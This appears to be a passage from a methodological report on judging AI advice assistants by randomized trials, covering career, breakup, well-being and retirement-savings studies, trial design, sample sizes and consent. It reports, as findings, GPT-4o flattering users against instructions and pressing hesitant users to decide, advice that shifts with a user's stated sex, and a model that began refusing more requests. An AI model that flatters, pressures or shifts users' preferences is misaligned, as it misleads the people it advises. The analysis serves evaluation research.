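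Several registered trials could help answer these questions, but none has posted results. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) describes a trial that gives half of a group of entrepreneurs in Kampala a language model customized to help them understand their customers. *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed* (2026) covers a trial in Tanzania that is due to end in December 2026. *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia* (Cirera, 2026) describes plans to measure profits and to show owners how they compare with others in their industry, because many may overestimate how well they are doing. The final survey in Indonesia is due in 2027.

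## Personal advice, where outcomes come late and goals differ

The Kenyan business owners could count their profits after two months, but someone who asks an assistant whether to change careers, have an operation or leave a partner may wait years to find out how the decision turned out. Two people who made the same choice may also judge the results differently because they wanted different things.

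*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that faced this problem. Young adults spent four days reflecting on their careers, either by talking with GPT-4o or by answering nearly the same questions on a written form. In the larger of the trial's two samples, those who talked with the AI were slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful about them afterward, but also more flexible. More doubt could help a student who chose medicine to please her parents but would probably be a loss for one who loves medicine, and the average effect on doubt doesn't distinguish between these cases.

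Evaluators can track what happens to people after they receive advice, simulate what would happen if they took it, or ask them later whether they are glad they took it.

### Following people up

In a UK AI Security Institute trial by Luettgau and colleagues, personal advice from GPT-4o brought no lasting gain in well-being over a chat about hobbies. Participants each picked a topic (health, careers or relationships), and the researchers then randomly assigned them to one of nine conditions. Eight offered personal advice, in every combination of three features: whether the model's instructions emphasized safety, whether its suggestions were specific or general, and whether it had access to the person's questionnaire answers. The ninth was the hobby chat. Participants answered questions about mood, anxiety, sleep, work and social life before the chat, right after it and two to three weeks later,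 and the researchers combined the answers into one well-being score.

Of the people who got personal advice, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's suggestions, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% acted on the advice. Straight after the chat, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower on well-being than the hobby group. By the follow-up, the difference was −0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04. Giving the chatbot personal information raised well-being at follow-up by 0.05 compared with withholding it, but people who did so still didn't score higher than the hobby group.

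The hobby chat was a demanding comparison because it also offered friendly attention and a fair number of suggestions. By the follow-up, well-being in both groups had returned to roughly its starting level. This makes a large benefit over using no chatbot unlikely, although the researchers had no group without one.

*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026) used an easier comparison and found a clear gain. All 254 participants, adults who had been through a breakup, filled in a survey, and a randomly assigned group then talked for about 20 minutes with a chatbot built on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The chatbot led people to question painful beliefs, such as "I'll never find love again". Both groups started at about 35 points on a distress scale. A week later, the chatbot group had improved by 9.2 points and the survey-only group by 3.7. After about a month the figures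 were 9.8 and 7.3, so the survey-only group had largely caught up.

This doesn't contradict the UK result. Menzel and colleagues tested a purpose-built program and measured distress about the breakup, which such a program is much more likely to change than general well-being. A chat about hobbies might also have reduced that distress more than a survey did. About a third of their participants didn't complete the one-week follow-up, compared with about 5% who dropped out between sessions in the UK trial.

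Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026), in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, randomly assigned 517 employed adults to set three career goals unaided, after a written questionnaire, or with an AI coach built on Claude. Two weeks later, average self-rated progress was 3.02 out of 7 with no help, 3.34 with the questionnaire and 3.45 with the coach. The difference between the coach and no help was statistically significant (p = 0.016), but the difference between the coach and the questionnaire was not (p = 0.54). Right after the session, users had been more willing to recommend the coach than the questionnaire, by 0.52 SD, but two weeks later that advantage was no longer statistically significant. A developer who compared the coach only with no help would attribute the gain to the conversation, although the questionnaire might have produced most of it.

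A general well-being score can also miss good advice. Suppose the UK chatbot had raised well-being by 0.2 for one participant in ten and done nothing for the rest. The average gain would be 0.02, well inside the trial's margin of error. Three weeks is too soon to judge many decisions. Someone who leaves an office job to train as a nurse may be tired and short of money at that point even if the decision was right.

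The figure for following advice has its own weakness, because it relies on self-reports. Someone whose chatbot suggested more exercise may take one walk and say she followed the advice, or may have been about to join a gym anyway. People were more likely to follow advice that surprised them, which suggests that the chatbot changed some decisions, though this is only a correlation.

Luettgau and colleagues ran the trial in July 2025 with a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, so the model is now two and a half years old. Each person used it once, and a filter replaced potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them. Real users come back, often to assistants that remember them. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with an AI on five consecutive days. Changes in how competent, useful and close the AI seemed came more from repeated use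 than from personalization. But the study had no comparison group without an AI, and its research questions were about how people relate to the AI, not whether their relationships improved. We can't infer from either study what a year of advice from a current model does to someone's life.

Researchers can try to predict late outcomes from early ones instead of waiting years. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Career Guidance in Kenya* (Baier, 2026) describes a trial of about 4,000 young jobseekers who get guidance from an AI, a human mentor, both or neither. Baier will measure employment and earnings after six to nine months, then use a separate long-running survey of Kenyans to project job quality and earnings four years out. The projection is reliable only if early success predicts the same later outcomes with guidance as without it. If the AI hurries people into jobs they soon leave, the projection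 will overstate how well they do later.

### Simulating a lifetime

Advice about saving for retirement takes about 40 years to pay off, far too long for any follow-up. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, simulated those years instead. They asked about 1,000 US adults to write the messages they would send an AI when asking how much to spend and how to invest. They then created 1,000 simulated people, who start at age 22 with no savings, and repeated the same steps for each year of their lives:

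1. Pick a message written by a real person of similar age, income and employment status, and replace its figures with the simulated person's own.
2. Send it to GPT-5.2 and get advice.
3. Have a second model turn the advice into dollar amounts for spending, saving and each type of investment.
4. Draw that year's pay, job changes and market returns at random, update the person's finances and move on to the next year.

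Choukhmane and colleagues compared the results with what the survey respondents did and with life-cycle theory, the standard economic account of how people should spread their spending over a lifetime. A third of respondents owned no stocks, while more than 99% of the simulated people did at some point. In every age group, more than 20% of respondents had less than $10,000 in financial wealth, while nearly all the simulated people had passed that level by age 30. GPT-5.2 recommended holding a smaller share in stocks after age 45, consistent with the theory, and put little money into individual companies or cryptocurrency.

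The advice was worse on finer points. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income and spending both fell by about half, although they had savings for this situation. In retirement they spent their money too slowly, usually following a popular rule of withdrawing no more than 4% a year. GPT-5.2 also let the share held in stocks drift with the market. When the researchers wrote the messages themselves, with full financial details and references to economic theory, the advice on job loss and retirement improved, but the share held in stocks still drifted.

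How people asked for advice also affected how rich they became in the simulation. To measure this, the researchers reran it using only one group's messages at a time, with the same random changes in pay and markets.

| Whose messages the simulation used | Wealth at 60 compared with the opposite group | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| People with low financial literacy | −$45,900 (−4.1%) | Less in stocks |
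| People who had not used AI for financial advice | −$99,800 (−5.7%) | Less saving |
| Women | −$59,900 (−4.1%) | Less in stocks |

Men's messages mentioned stocks and investment strategies more often, while women's mentioned debt more often. The researchers took messages that didn't reveal the writer's sex and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. The added sentence alone accounted for about a third of the difference in recommended stock holdings, and the wording of the messages accounted for the rest.

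The poorer group in each row may not have received worse advice. Holding less in stocks also means taking less risk, which some people want. Because GPT-5.2 generally recommended more saving than the theory implies, people whose messages led to less saving may have received advice closer to the theory. The dollar amounts are also imprecise, with a standard error of about $26,000 on the first one.

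Differences of this kind also appear outside financial advice. Ngangoue, Schotter and Wang (2026), in *Life's Big Decisions in the Age of AI*, studied ChatGPT's advice on decisions such as marrying, having a child or getting an education. The advice tended to confirm the choices that low-income groups already make and to question those of high-income groups.

The simulation's largest assumption is that people follow the advice every year for life. Converting the advice into dollar amounts also takes considerable judgment. In an example from Choukhmane and colleagues, GPT-5.2 advised a 22-year-old earning $29,480 to save 15–30% of her income, but added that "even $50–$200/mo is fine". The second model recorded $6,633 in savings for the year, though a real person could save $50 a month, or $600, and reasonably believe she had followed the advice.

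Future returns, which the simulation takes from the history of US markets, matter about as much. Someone who invests $5,000 a year for 40 years ends up with about $1 million at a 7% annual return but only about $600,000 at 5%. The simulated people also can't borrow, and the model leaves out the debts and other setbacks that many respondents have had. Not all of the gap between the simulated people and the respondents therefore comes from the advice.

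Comparisons within the simulation are more reliable, because the same assumptions apply to both sides. A developer could use the simulation to see whether a new model handles job loss better than an old one, and simulated outcomes can also serve as a training signal. But a simulation needs a well-tested model of the world, which economists have for retirement savings but nobody has for marriage.

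### Asking whether they are glad

The office manager knows what she wanted from a job, so a year later she could judge for herself whether she was right to quit, though her judgment may be wrong in ways she can't detect.

Luck is the easiest of these to deal with, because it averages out across thousands of users.

Rationalization biases satisfaction ratings in a way that averaging over many people doesn't remove. Suppose quitting leaves people half a point less satisfied on a 10-point scale than staying would, but those who quit add a full point to their ratings because they don't want to admit a mistake. An assistant that persuades people to quit will then appear to raise their satisfaction by half a point when it actually lowers it by half a point. Random assignment won't remove this error, because the advice changes which choice people have to defend.

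False beliefs don't average out either. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, users gave favorable ratings to conversations in which they seemed to have adopted false beliefs.

People can also credit advice with an improvement that had another cause. At the follow-up in the UK trial, participants answered the question "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" Those who said they had followed the advice answered about 1 point higher on a 5-point scale than those who hadn't. The gap was the same in the hobby group. Without that group, a researcher might have mistaken the whole gap for a benefit of personal advice.

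Later judgments are more informative when chance determines what people are told to do. In *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2021) had people struggling with a decision toss a coin. For important decisions, such as quitting a job or ending a relationship, those assigned a change by the toss were more likely to make it. Six months later, they were happier and more satisfied with their decisions than those assigned no change. Happiness is probably the safer measure, since people can report it without defending a choice.

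The coin toss carried no information about anyone's job or partner, so its value of information was zero. If Levitt's result holds for undecided people in general, a leaflet telling them to make the change would benefit them. So would an assistant that encouraged every undecided user to make the change, even if its advice took no account of their circumstances. To show that an assistant helps more than this blanket encouragement, an evaluator would have to compare it with the leaflet.

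### Is it paternalistic to measure outcomes?

A user might reasonably object to a researcher inspecting her savings and sleep to decide whether an answer she liked served her well, because a thumbs up at least records her own opinion.

The savings simulation shows why she might worry. Choukhmane and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's advice would be ideal for a person who valued spending next year about 4% more than the same spending today. Economists usually assume that people value spending today more. The researchers suggest that the model's advice may be paternalistic, pushing people to save more than they would choose to. A 30-year-old who spends the money on her small children isn't making a mistake just because she will have less at 60.

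Many people also want comfort more than a better decision. In *From Content to Strategy* (2026), an interview study of people who use AI for help with relationships, about half said the AI had little or no effect on those relationships. Most of them wanted to keep using it anyway, and one said it had helped with their emotions. An evaluator who counted only mended relationships would miss this benefit. Usage figures would understate the benefit to the people whose relationships the AI had helped most, who tended to use it less over time because they had learned to manage on their own.

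Comfort also depends on whether people get it from the source they want. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or a person, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. Only those who had preferred the AI rated its support as better than a person's. An evaluator who looked only at the overall average would underestimate what the AI offers people who seek it out.

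These are good reasons to count comfort as an outcome, but they don't make approval an adequate measure. Menzel and colleagues measured relief from distress a week and a month later and compared the results with those of people who had no chatbot. Relying on approval doesn't always respect the user, either. If she likes an answer because it misled her about her chances, her thumbs up isn't an informed opinion.

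It is paternalistic to judge advice by goals someone else chose for the user. Evaluators can avoid this by asking users to state their own goals before they get any advice. Baier plans to do this in a trial in Kenya, where one of the main outcomes is the quality of the job each person ends up with, scored by what that person said they wanted from a job before the guidance began.

Suppose a new job pays $5,000 a year more but adds 80 minutes a day to the commute. One woman says beforehand that she would give up $100 a year for each minute cut from her daily commute. By her own standards, the extra commuting costs $8,000 a year, so the job would leave her $3,000 worse off. Another woman puts the figure at $30 a minute, so the extra commuting costs her $2,400 and the job would leave her $2,600 better off. An evaluator can score both decisions without having an opinion on commuting. The same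 method works for someone who says she mainly wants to be heard, or who wants to feel better but not if it means losing her brother.

### When the advice changes the goals

This works only if people state their goals before the advice can influence them. In the trial by Schimpf and colleagues, people set their goals during or after the coaching, and the AI coach's clients set much more specific goals, averaging 2.04 on a 4-point scale of specificity, compared with 0.85 after the questionnaire. Specific goals may help people make progress or just make progress easier to notice. A coach could also raise its score by steering people toward easy goals, although participants in the three groups rated their goals as about equally difficult.

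Some goals are hard to state in advance. Ngangoue and colleagues call decisions such as having a child "transformative". A woman who has never had a child can say how much she values her free time now, but she may value it very differently afterward, whatever advice she received.

Advice can also change what people want. Suppose the woman with the $100 figure talks to an assistant about her career, comes away caring less about her evenings, and lowers the figure to $30. Taking the job leaves her $3,000 worse off by the goals she had before the conversation, but $2,600 better off by the goals she has now. We can't determine which figure is right by collecting more data on her commute.

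Judging advice by people's later goals would let an assistant earn credit for making people want what it provides. In a 28-day study that Shi and colleagues ran with OpenAI, 981 people talked to an AI every day. When the conversations were personal, people's preferences shifted toward AI and away from other people. Judged by their new preferences, the AI would look like a better source of support than before, even if its replies hadn't changed. But using only the earlier goals would give an assistant no credit for helping the reluctant medical student realize that she never wanted to be a doctor.

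How the change came about seems to matter. A student who drops medicine after learning what a doctor's week is like has better grounds than one who drops it because an assistant kept pressing her. Nepal and colleagues examined all 17,930 turns in the career conversations and found that GPT-4o often asked people to decide again when they hesitated. The people it pressed most ended up most doubtful, though it may have pressed them more because they had more doubts and so hesitated more. GPT-4o also praised people in half of its turns, despite instructions not to flatter, but the praise was not linked to any outcome.

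Baier's trial could better separate the effects of information from those of pressure. Everyone who uses the AI gets a recommendation, and a random half then have a further conversation that encourages them to act on it. The AI is instructed to present trade-offs honestly, respect the person's autonomy and avoid pushing jobs that are merely easy to get. If the extra conversation makes people act sooner but also more likely to regret it and leave, it probably persuaded them without informing them. An earlier registration of *AI, Human, and Hybrid Career Guidance in Kenya* also listed a measure of how far people's preferences shifted. The trial is due to end in July 2027.

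*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that no single score can settle what is in a user's interests, and recommends that researchers specify what would count as a change for the worse, and why. When advice may alter people's goals, researchers could score each decision twice, by the goals the person held before the advice and by those they held afterward. The change in goals affects the verdict only if the two scores differ, in which case someone has to read the conversations to find out what changed people's minds.

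## Designing a trial of an AI assistant

A randomized trial could show whether an assistant helps people like the office manager decide whether to leave a job. But the trial may take a year and thousands of participants, so the developer should first look for faults that it can find more quickly and with fewer participants.

### Cheaper checks before the trial

*An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* (Abrol, Chia and colleagues) sorts evaluations of AI tools into four levels. The Agency Fund, a nonprofit funder, first developed the framework for organizations that use AI to fight poverty.

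| Level | Question | What the developer of a job adviser could do |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Does the AI behave as intended? | Compare its answers with experts' answers to the same questions |
| Product | Do people use it? | Count how many try it and how many come back |
| User | Does it change what people think, feel and do? | Ask what they believed before and after, and what they did next |
| Impact | Does it improve their lives? | Run a randomized trial and measure outcomes |

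For the model check, the Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) recommends at least 30–50 test questions, with experts reviewing the answers. To look for flattery, the developer could write two versions of each question with the same facts, one from someone leaning toward quitting and one from someone leaning toward staying. If the recommendation changes with the person's leaning, the developer needs to fix the assistant before anyone pays for a trial. A set this small will reveal common faults but is too small to measure rare ones. If 5 answers out of 50 are bad, the true rate could be from about 4% to 21%.

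The product check needs more care, because repeat use is a form of approval. Abrol and colleagues suggest, for example, testing whether a chatty or a concise farming coach keeps more of its users. An assistant nobody uses can't help anyone, but a developer that picks the version with the highest retention before the trial begins may pick a version that flatters users. It would be safer to set a minimum level of use and include every version that reaches it in the trial.

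A user survey can show whether a trial is worth its cost. FarmerChat gives farming advice to about 1.6 million people in six countries. *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation*, from the Center for Global Development, reports that around seven in ten users surveyed in Kenya said they had acted on the advice. The organization behind FarmerChat treated this as a reason to go ahead with randomized trials. Trials are still needed after such a survey because people can follow advice without being better off, as the UK trial of personal advice showed.

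### The steps of the trial

1. Choose one main outcome, write down the analysis and the rule for acting on the result, and register all of this publicly.
2. Sample decisions from real use, with extra high-stakes ones.
3. Choose what the comparison group will get.
4. Ask everyone what they are leaning toward, how sure they are and what they want from the decision.
5. Randomly assign people to the assistant or the comparison. If nobody can be kept from using the assistant, randomly encourage some people to use it.
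6. Ask for a rating straight after the advice.
7. Record what each person decides and, later, how it turned out.
8. Ask for the same rating again once the person has seen the outcome.
9. Compare the groups as assigned, then compare people who had the same leaning.

The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* advises departments to consult evaluation specialists as early as possible, while still designing the AI system. This is sensible for an assistant too, because once users have seen its advice, it is too late to ask what they were leaning toward.

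### Which decisions to include

A trial should use decisions that people bring to the assistant, because invented ones are usually tidier. But most real questions are about small things, so a simple random sample would contain few of the decisions that matter most.

Suppose 900 of every 1,000 decisions have about $50 at stake and 100 have about $5,000. The assistant makes people $2 on each small decision and loses them $50 on each large one. It improves 90% of decisions but loses people $3,200 in total, or $3.20 per decision. To measure both effects well, the developer could sample 500 decisions of each kind. When averaging the dollar results, it would weight each small decision by 1.8 and each large one by 0.2 to restore the true mix.

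If the outcome is the share of good decisions, or a score in standard deviations, the developer has to weight each decision by its stakes. Otherwise choosing a restaurant counts as much as choosing a mortgage.

### What to compare the assistant with

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run trials of access to AI. One of them pointed out that the effect of an AI tool is "always relative to something", since the comparison group will have some technology available. Trials that give the comparison group different technology therefore measure different effects.

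| The comparison group gets | What the trial estimates | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | The gain over deciding without it | People may use another chatbot anyway |
| Web search | The gain over an easy alternative | Search results now include AI answers |
| The previous model | The gain from the new version | Both versions could be worthless |
| A human adviser | Whether the assistant is as good as a person | Advisers are expensive and vary in skill |

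A developer deciding whether to offer the assistant should compare it with whatever people would otherwise use. If the decision is whether to release an update, the developer should compare the update with the previous model, ideally with a third group that gets neither version. When a trial compares two versions, users needn't know which one they have. This is a large advantage because people who know they have been given an AI may do better or worse as a result of their expectations.

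Comparison groups without AI are becoming hard to maintain. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, warns that participants may use chatbots after hours. It also describes trials that limit the comparison group to something like the online resources of 2023. That makes sense for measuring everything AI adds to a dangerous skill, but people deciding about a job today can also use newer resources. A developer that wants to know what its own assistant adds can let the comparison group search as usual and record what they use. Some of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested letting participants admit at the end that they broke the rules, without losing their payment.

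### What to ask before the advice

Everyone, including people who will get no advice, should answer the questions about leaning, confidence and goals. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* describes an experiment about how to split a donation. Only the participants who would receive advice stated a preference first, so a difference between the groups could have come from stating a preference rather than from the advice. The researchers also couldn't compare advised and unadvised people who had started with the same leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann avoided both problems by asking everyone first.

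Someone who has just typed "I'm leaning toward quitting" may be more reluctant to change her mind, so asking the question could make the trial understate how much the advice changes decisions in ordinary use. The developer can check for this by skipping the question for a random fifth of the people in each group and seeing whether their decisions differ from those of the rest of that group.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations, advises collecting this information before assigning anyone to a group, because people may describe their plans differently once they know whether they'll get the assistant. The developer can also use the answers to balance the groups, by randomizing separately among people leaning towards each option. It's usually better to randomize people than individual decisions, because what someone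 learns from the assistant about one decision may affect their next.

### What to record afterward

Soon afterward, while people still remember accurately, the developer should ask them what they decided, using the same questions in every group. "I haven't decided yet" should be an option. If the outcome will take years, independent career advisers could score each decision in the meantime. They would see the person's circumstances and goals, but not her group or what the assistant told her.

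Asking users to rate the advice both before and after they know the outcome takes little more work than asking once. Developers already use the first kind of rating, so it shows what they would have concluded without the trial. The second shows whether ratings match the value of the advice more closely once users know the outcome.

The main analysis should include everyone in the group they were assigned to, even people who never opened the assistant. Dropping them would mean comparing the more motivated part of one group with all of the other. The next analysis should compare people by which way they were leaning, since changes in opposite directions can cancel out, as they did in Telangana.

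### When access can't be withheld

In an encouragement design, the developer invites a randomly chosen half of the participants to consult the assistant about their decision. This design is useful when the assistant is free on people's phones, because the developer can't stop the other half from using it.

Suppose 60% of the invited people consult the assistant and 35% of the others consult it anyway. The invitation therefore changed the behavior of 25% of people. If decisions in the invited group are better by 0.05 SD on average, that gain must have come from this 25%, so the effect on them is 0.05/0.25 = 0.2 SD. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect* explains that people who would have behaved the same way with or without the invitation have the same outcomes in both groups, so they can't cause a difference.

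*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) uses the same method. Employers randomly assigned licenses for Microsoft's Copilot, but many workers who got one didn't use it regularly. The researchers therefore used the random assignment to estimate Copilot's effect on workers who became regular users because they got a license.

The method assumes that the invitation affects decisions only by getting people to consult the assistant. But an invitation also reminds people to think about their decision, which might help by itself. If the reminder alone improved the decisions of everyone invited by 0.02 SD, only 0.03 of the 0.05 SD would come from the advice, and the true effect on the 25% would be 0.12 SD instead of 0.2. Dividing by a quarter multiplies any such error by four. The simplest remedy is to send the other half an equally long reminder to think the decision over, without mentioning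 the assistant.

A trial's estimate also depends on how it defines "consulting" the assistant. *How assigned AI use before class shapes active student engagement in class* (2026) counts only conversations above a minimum length, and acknowledges that shorter ones might also have had an effect. If they did, the estimate overstates the effect of the longer conversations. To check for this, the researchers repeated the analysis with thresholds from four to ten minutes.

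Even a perfect encouragement trial measures the effect only on people who would consult the assistant if invited but not otherwise. The 35% who would have consulted it anyway include its most devoted users, and flattery may affect them quite differently.

### How many people the trial needs

With $n$ people in each group, the typical chance error in the difference between the groups is $\sqrt{2/n}$ SD. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of finding a real effect at the usual 5% significance level, and for that the effect has to be 2.8 times the chance error. The number of people needed in each group is therefore

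$$n = \frac{2 \times 2.8^2}{d^2} = \frac{15.68}{d^2}$$

where $d$ is the effect in standard deviations. Halving the effect quadruples the number.

| Effect | People per group | If the effect reaches only a quarter of people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 SD | 392 | 6,272 |
| 0.1 SD | 1,568 | 25,088 |
| 0.06 SD | About 4,360 | About 69,700 |

The last column shows why trials of advice need so many people. If the advice changes a quarter of decisions and improves those by 0.2 SD, the average improvement is 0.05 SD, and detecting it takes 16 times as many people as detecting an average improvement of 0.2 SD. The World Bank's *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited* gives the general rule for programs that only some people take up. Compared with full take-up, a trial needs four times the sample at 50% take-up and 100 times at 10%. The rule overstates the sample needed if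 the people who take up a program are the ones who gain most from it, which may be true of advice if it mainly changes the minds of people who were about to make a mistake.

The multiplication applies only if the starting figure is the effect on people whose decisions changed. Conlon and Schwardmann's 0.12 SD gain in accuracy is already an average over everyone who chatted, so a trial designed to detect it needs about 1,090 people per group.

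Many trials of AI are much too small to detect effects of this size. The 16 trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants. With that many people split into two groups of 55, a trial can reliably detect only effects above about 0.5 SD.

*Principles and Guidelines* recommends a stricter threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims about AI, though it allows a looser one for very large preregistered trials. At 0.005, the trial needs about 70% more people, or roughly 2,660 per group to detect an effect of 0.1 SD.

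A developer can make a trial more precise without recruiting more people. If a measure taken before the trial has a correlation of 0.7 with the outcome, adjusting for it cuts the required number of people roughly in half. The developer could also include only people who say they are unsure. If the advice changes half of their decisions instead of a quarter, the trial needs a quarter as many people, although the result then applies only to people who are unsure.

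Comparing the effects of advice on people with different leanings normally takes a larger trial than measuring its average effect. Each leaning includes only some of the participants, and subtracting one noisy estimate from another adds noise, so detecting a difference of a given size takes about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of that size. But advice that corrects mistakes may well move people in opposite directions, which makes the difference larger. If it makes those leaning toward quitting 0.1 SD less likely to quit and the others 0.1 SD more likely, the two effects differ by 0.2 SD. If half the participants have each leaning, about 1,570 people in each trial group are enough to detect that difference, even though the average effect on quitting is zero.

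### Choosing between two versions

Suppose the developer tests two versions of the assistant with 1,600 users each, and gets these results:

| | Version A | Version B | B compared with A (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 84% | 78% | −6 points (−8.7 to −3.3) |
| Quality of decisions | – | – | +0.10 SD (0.03 to 0.17) |

Both differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. The developer should always report them together, because someone who saw only the first row would release A and someone who saw only the second would release B. *Principles and Guidelines* offers a template for stating a result, which includes the people, the comparison, the effect with its interval, the period and the limits. The developer could write: "Among US users deciding whether to leave a job, those assigned to B instead of A made decisions that were 0.10 SD better six months later (0.03 to 0.17)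 and were 6 points less likely to approve of the advice (3.3 to 8.7). We have not tested other kinds of decision."

The developer should choose a rule for what to do next before seeing the results. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes one that the streaming company Spotify uses. A change must improve at least one "success metric", and the results must rule out a fall of more than a set margin in each "guardrail metric". If the quality of decisions is the success metric and approval is the guardrail, B passes with a margin of 10 points, because the data rule out a fall that large, but fails with a margin of 5 points.

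The choice between A and B therefore depends on the margin, which the developer has to justify. The best reason to protect approval is that people who dislike an assistant may stop using it. Suppose A improves decisions by 0.10 SD compared with no assistant, and B by 0.20 SD. If the people who leave get no other advice, B does more good in total as long as it keeps more than half of the users A would have kept. If they switch to a rival as good as A, B does more good however many leave, though the developer loses their business. On these figures, a margin of 10 points looks reasonable for users, but measuring how many people leave would be better still.

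Spotify also checks whether any success or guardrail metric has clearly worsened. B would fail that check on approval, so a developer willing to give up some approval for better decisions has to exclude approval from the check.

Requiring a version to pass two tests also makes a good version more likely to fail by chance. If a good version has an 80% chance of passing each test, its chance of passing both could be as low as 60%. The developer can raise this to at least 80% by planning for a 90% chance on each test, which takes about 2,100 people per version for an effect of 0.1 SD.

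Alternatively, the developer could combine everything into a single score, and would then prefer A only if it considered one point of approval worth more than about 0.017 SD in decision quality. A single score makes the trade-off explicit, but Schultzberg and colleagues warn that agreeing on one usually takes lengthy research and that a complicated score is hard to interpret.

I would use the guardrail rule and add that if B fails only on approval, the developer should try giving B's recommendations more warmly instead of simply keeping A, since users may dislike how B talks more than what it advises.

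### How these trials go wrong

People may keep their most worrying decisions out of a trial because they don't want to risk being assigned no help. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, saw a similar problem when it randomly allowed or forbade AI on more than 800 programming tasks submitted by 57 developers. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others refused to take part at all. METR estimated that AI saved 18% of the time for developers from an earlier study and 4% for new ones, but concluded that both figures were probably too low. The assistant's developer can detect missing decisions by comparing the stakes and topics of those in the trial with those in ordinary use, and by counting the people who decline once they hear about the comparison group.

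Dropout can make a trial show an effect that doesn't exist. Suppose 30% of the 1,000 people in each group have a bad outcome, so the advice made no difference. In the comparison group, 10% of people skip the follow-up, whatever their outcome. In the assistant group, 10% of those with a good outcome skip it, but so do 40% of those with a bad one, because they are embarrassed to have followed a chatbot's advice. The developer then sees bad outcomes for 30% of the comparison group and only 22% of the assistant group. The difference in response rates, 90% in the comparison group and 81% in the assistant group, is a warning sign. The developer should work out how far the missing people could change the result. Here the assistant could have cut bad outcomes by as much as 19 percentage points or increased them by as much as 10.

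Invented payoffs are harder to spot because the final figure looks as reliable as any other. In the café example, the cautious adviser does better than the 80% one if a failed branch costs more than $80,000. If nobody knows what a failure costs, the developer should report that switching point, or a value curve if the decision is only whether to protect against something. If the switching point falls within the plausible range of costs, the trial hasn't shown which adviser is better.

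The more outcomes a trial measures, the more likely it is that at least one will be statistically significant by chance. If an assistant has no effect and the trial measures 20 independent outcomes, the chance of this is 64% at the usual threshold of 0.05 and about 10% at the stricter threshold of 0.005. Readers can check for selective reporting by comparing the published result with the registered plan. If the main outcome has changed, or the paper reports only three of 20 planned outcomes, the result deserves much less trust.

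A trial that measures only users' outcomes will miss effects on other people. An assistant that teaches tenants to bargain harder may help them at their landlords' expense, but the trial would count only the tenants' gain. If users agree, the developer could survey the other people affected. If thousands of people might get the same advice about which job to train for, the developer could vary the share of residents who use the assistant from town to town and see whether wages change.

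Finally, the developer may replace the model before the trial's results come out. The models in Bean and colleagues' medical trial were out of date by then. The developer may also change a model during a trial without announcing it. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees noticed that what was supposedly the same model had begun to refuse more requests. If every user gets the change at the same time, the comparison is still fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. The developer can prevent this by freezing the version, but outside researchers depend on the developer to do so.

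IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* suggests that a team run one full trial against a group with no assistant, then compare each new version with the last, using early measures that predicted the final outcome in the full trial. The team would run another full trial when the product, its users or the alternatives have changed enough. This is much cheaper than repeating the full trial every time, but the errors add up. If the first trial and four later comparisons each have 1,600 people per group, the 95% interval on the total gain is about ±0.16 SD, compared with ±0.07 for one trial. The estimated total will also tend to be too high, because the developer keeps the versions that looked better, and some of them looked better only by chance.

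### Consent and privacy

To measure outcomes, the developer has to collect personal information that ratings don't include, such as whether someone left her husband or how much she earns. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends that people consent by taking an action, rather than by leaving a pre-ticked box ticked, and that they can agree to some uses of their data and refuse others. Someone who agrees to answer a survey in six months hasn't agreed to let the developer train a model on her conversation. People who refuse to take part should keep their access to the assistant.

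The comparison group should usually get the assistant afterward. In *Real-World Challenges to Randomization and Their Solutions*, Heard, O'Toole and colleagues (2017) describe a trial that gave home computers to some students at the start of the school year and to the rest at the end. They warn that people who know something is coming may put off acting until it arrives, and that the comparison ends once everyone has it. If the trial concerns a single decision, the developer can largely avoid the second problem by giving people access after they decide, because someone who has already resigned can't use the assistant to decide whether to resign. But if the office manager knew she would get the assistant in a month, she might still wait for it. The developer should therefore tie access to a decision or a fixed final date, and check whether the comparison group is taking longer to decide.

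People who need help immediately, such as anyone who describes chest pain or a violent partner, shouldn't be in the comparison group, even if withholding help from them would make the trial more informative. The developer should also decide in advance how much harm in either group would be enough to stop the trial.

No single team needs to hold both the conversations and the outcomes. The developer can keep the conversations, an outside research group can run the surveys, and each can label its records with random numbers instead of names. A third party holds the list that links the two sets of records and releases only what the analysis needs. Researchers can also collect less data. To score a job decision by a participant's own goals, they need the participant's pay, hours and commute, not bank statements.

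These safeguards protect the user, but her conversations also describe people who never consented to the trial. If she asked about a quarrel with her brother, a researcher who contacted him to ask whether they made up would reveal that she had discussed him with a chatbot. The researcher would need her permission before contacting him and his permission before recording his answers.

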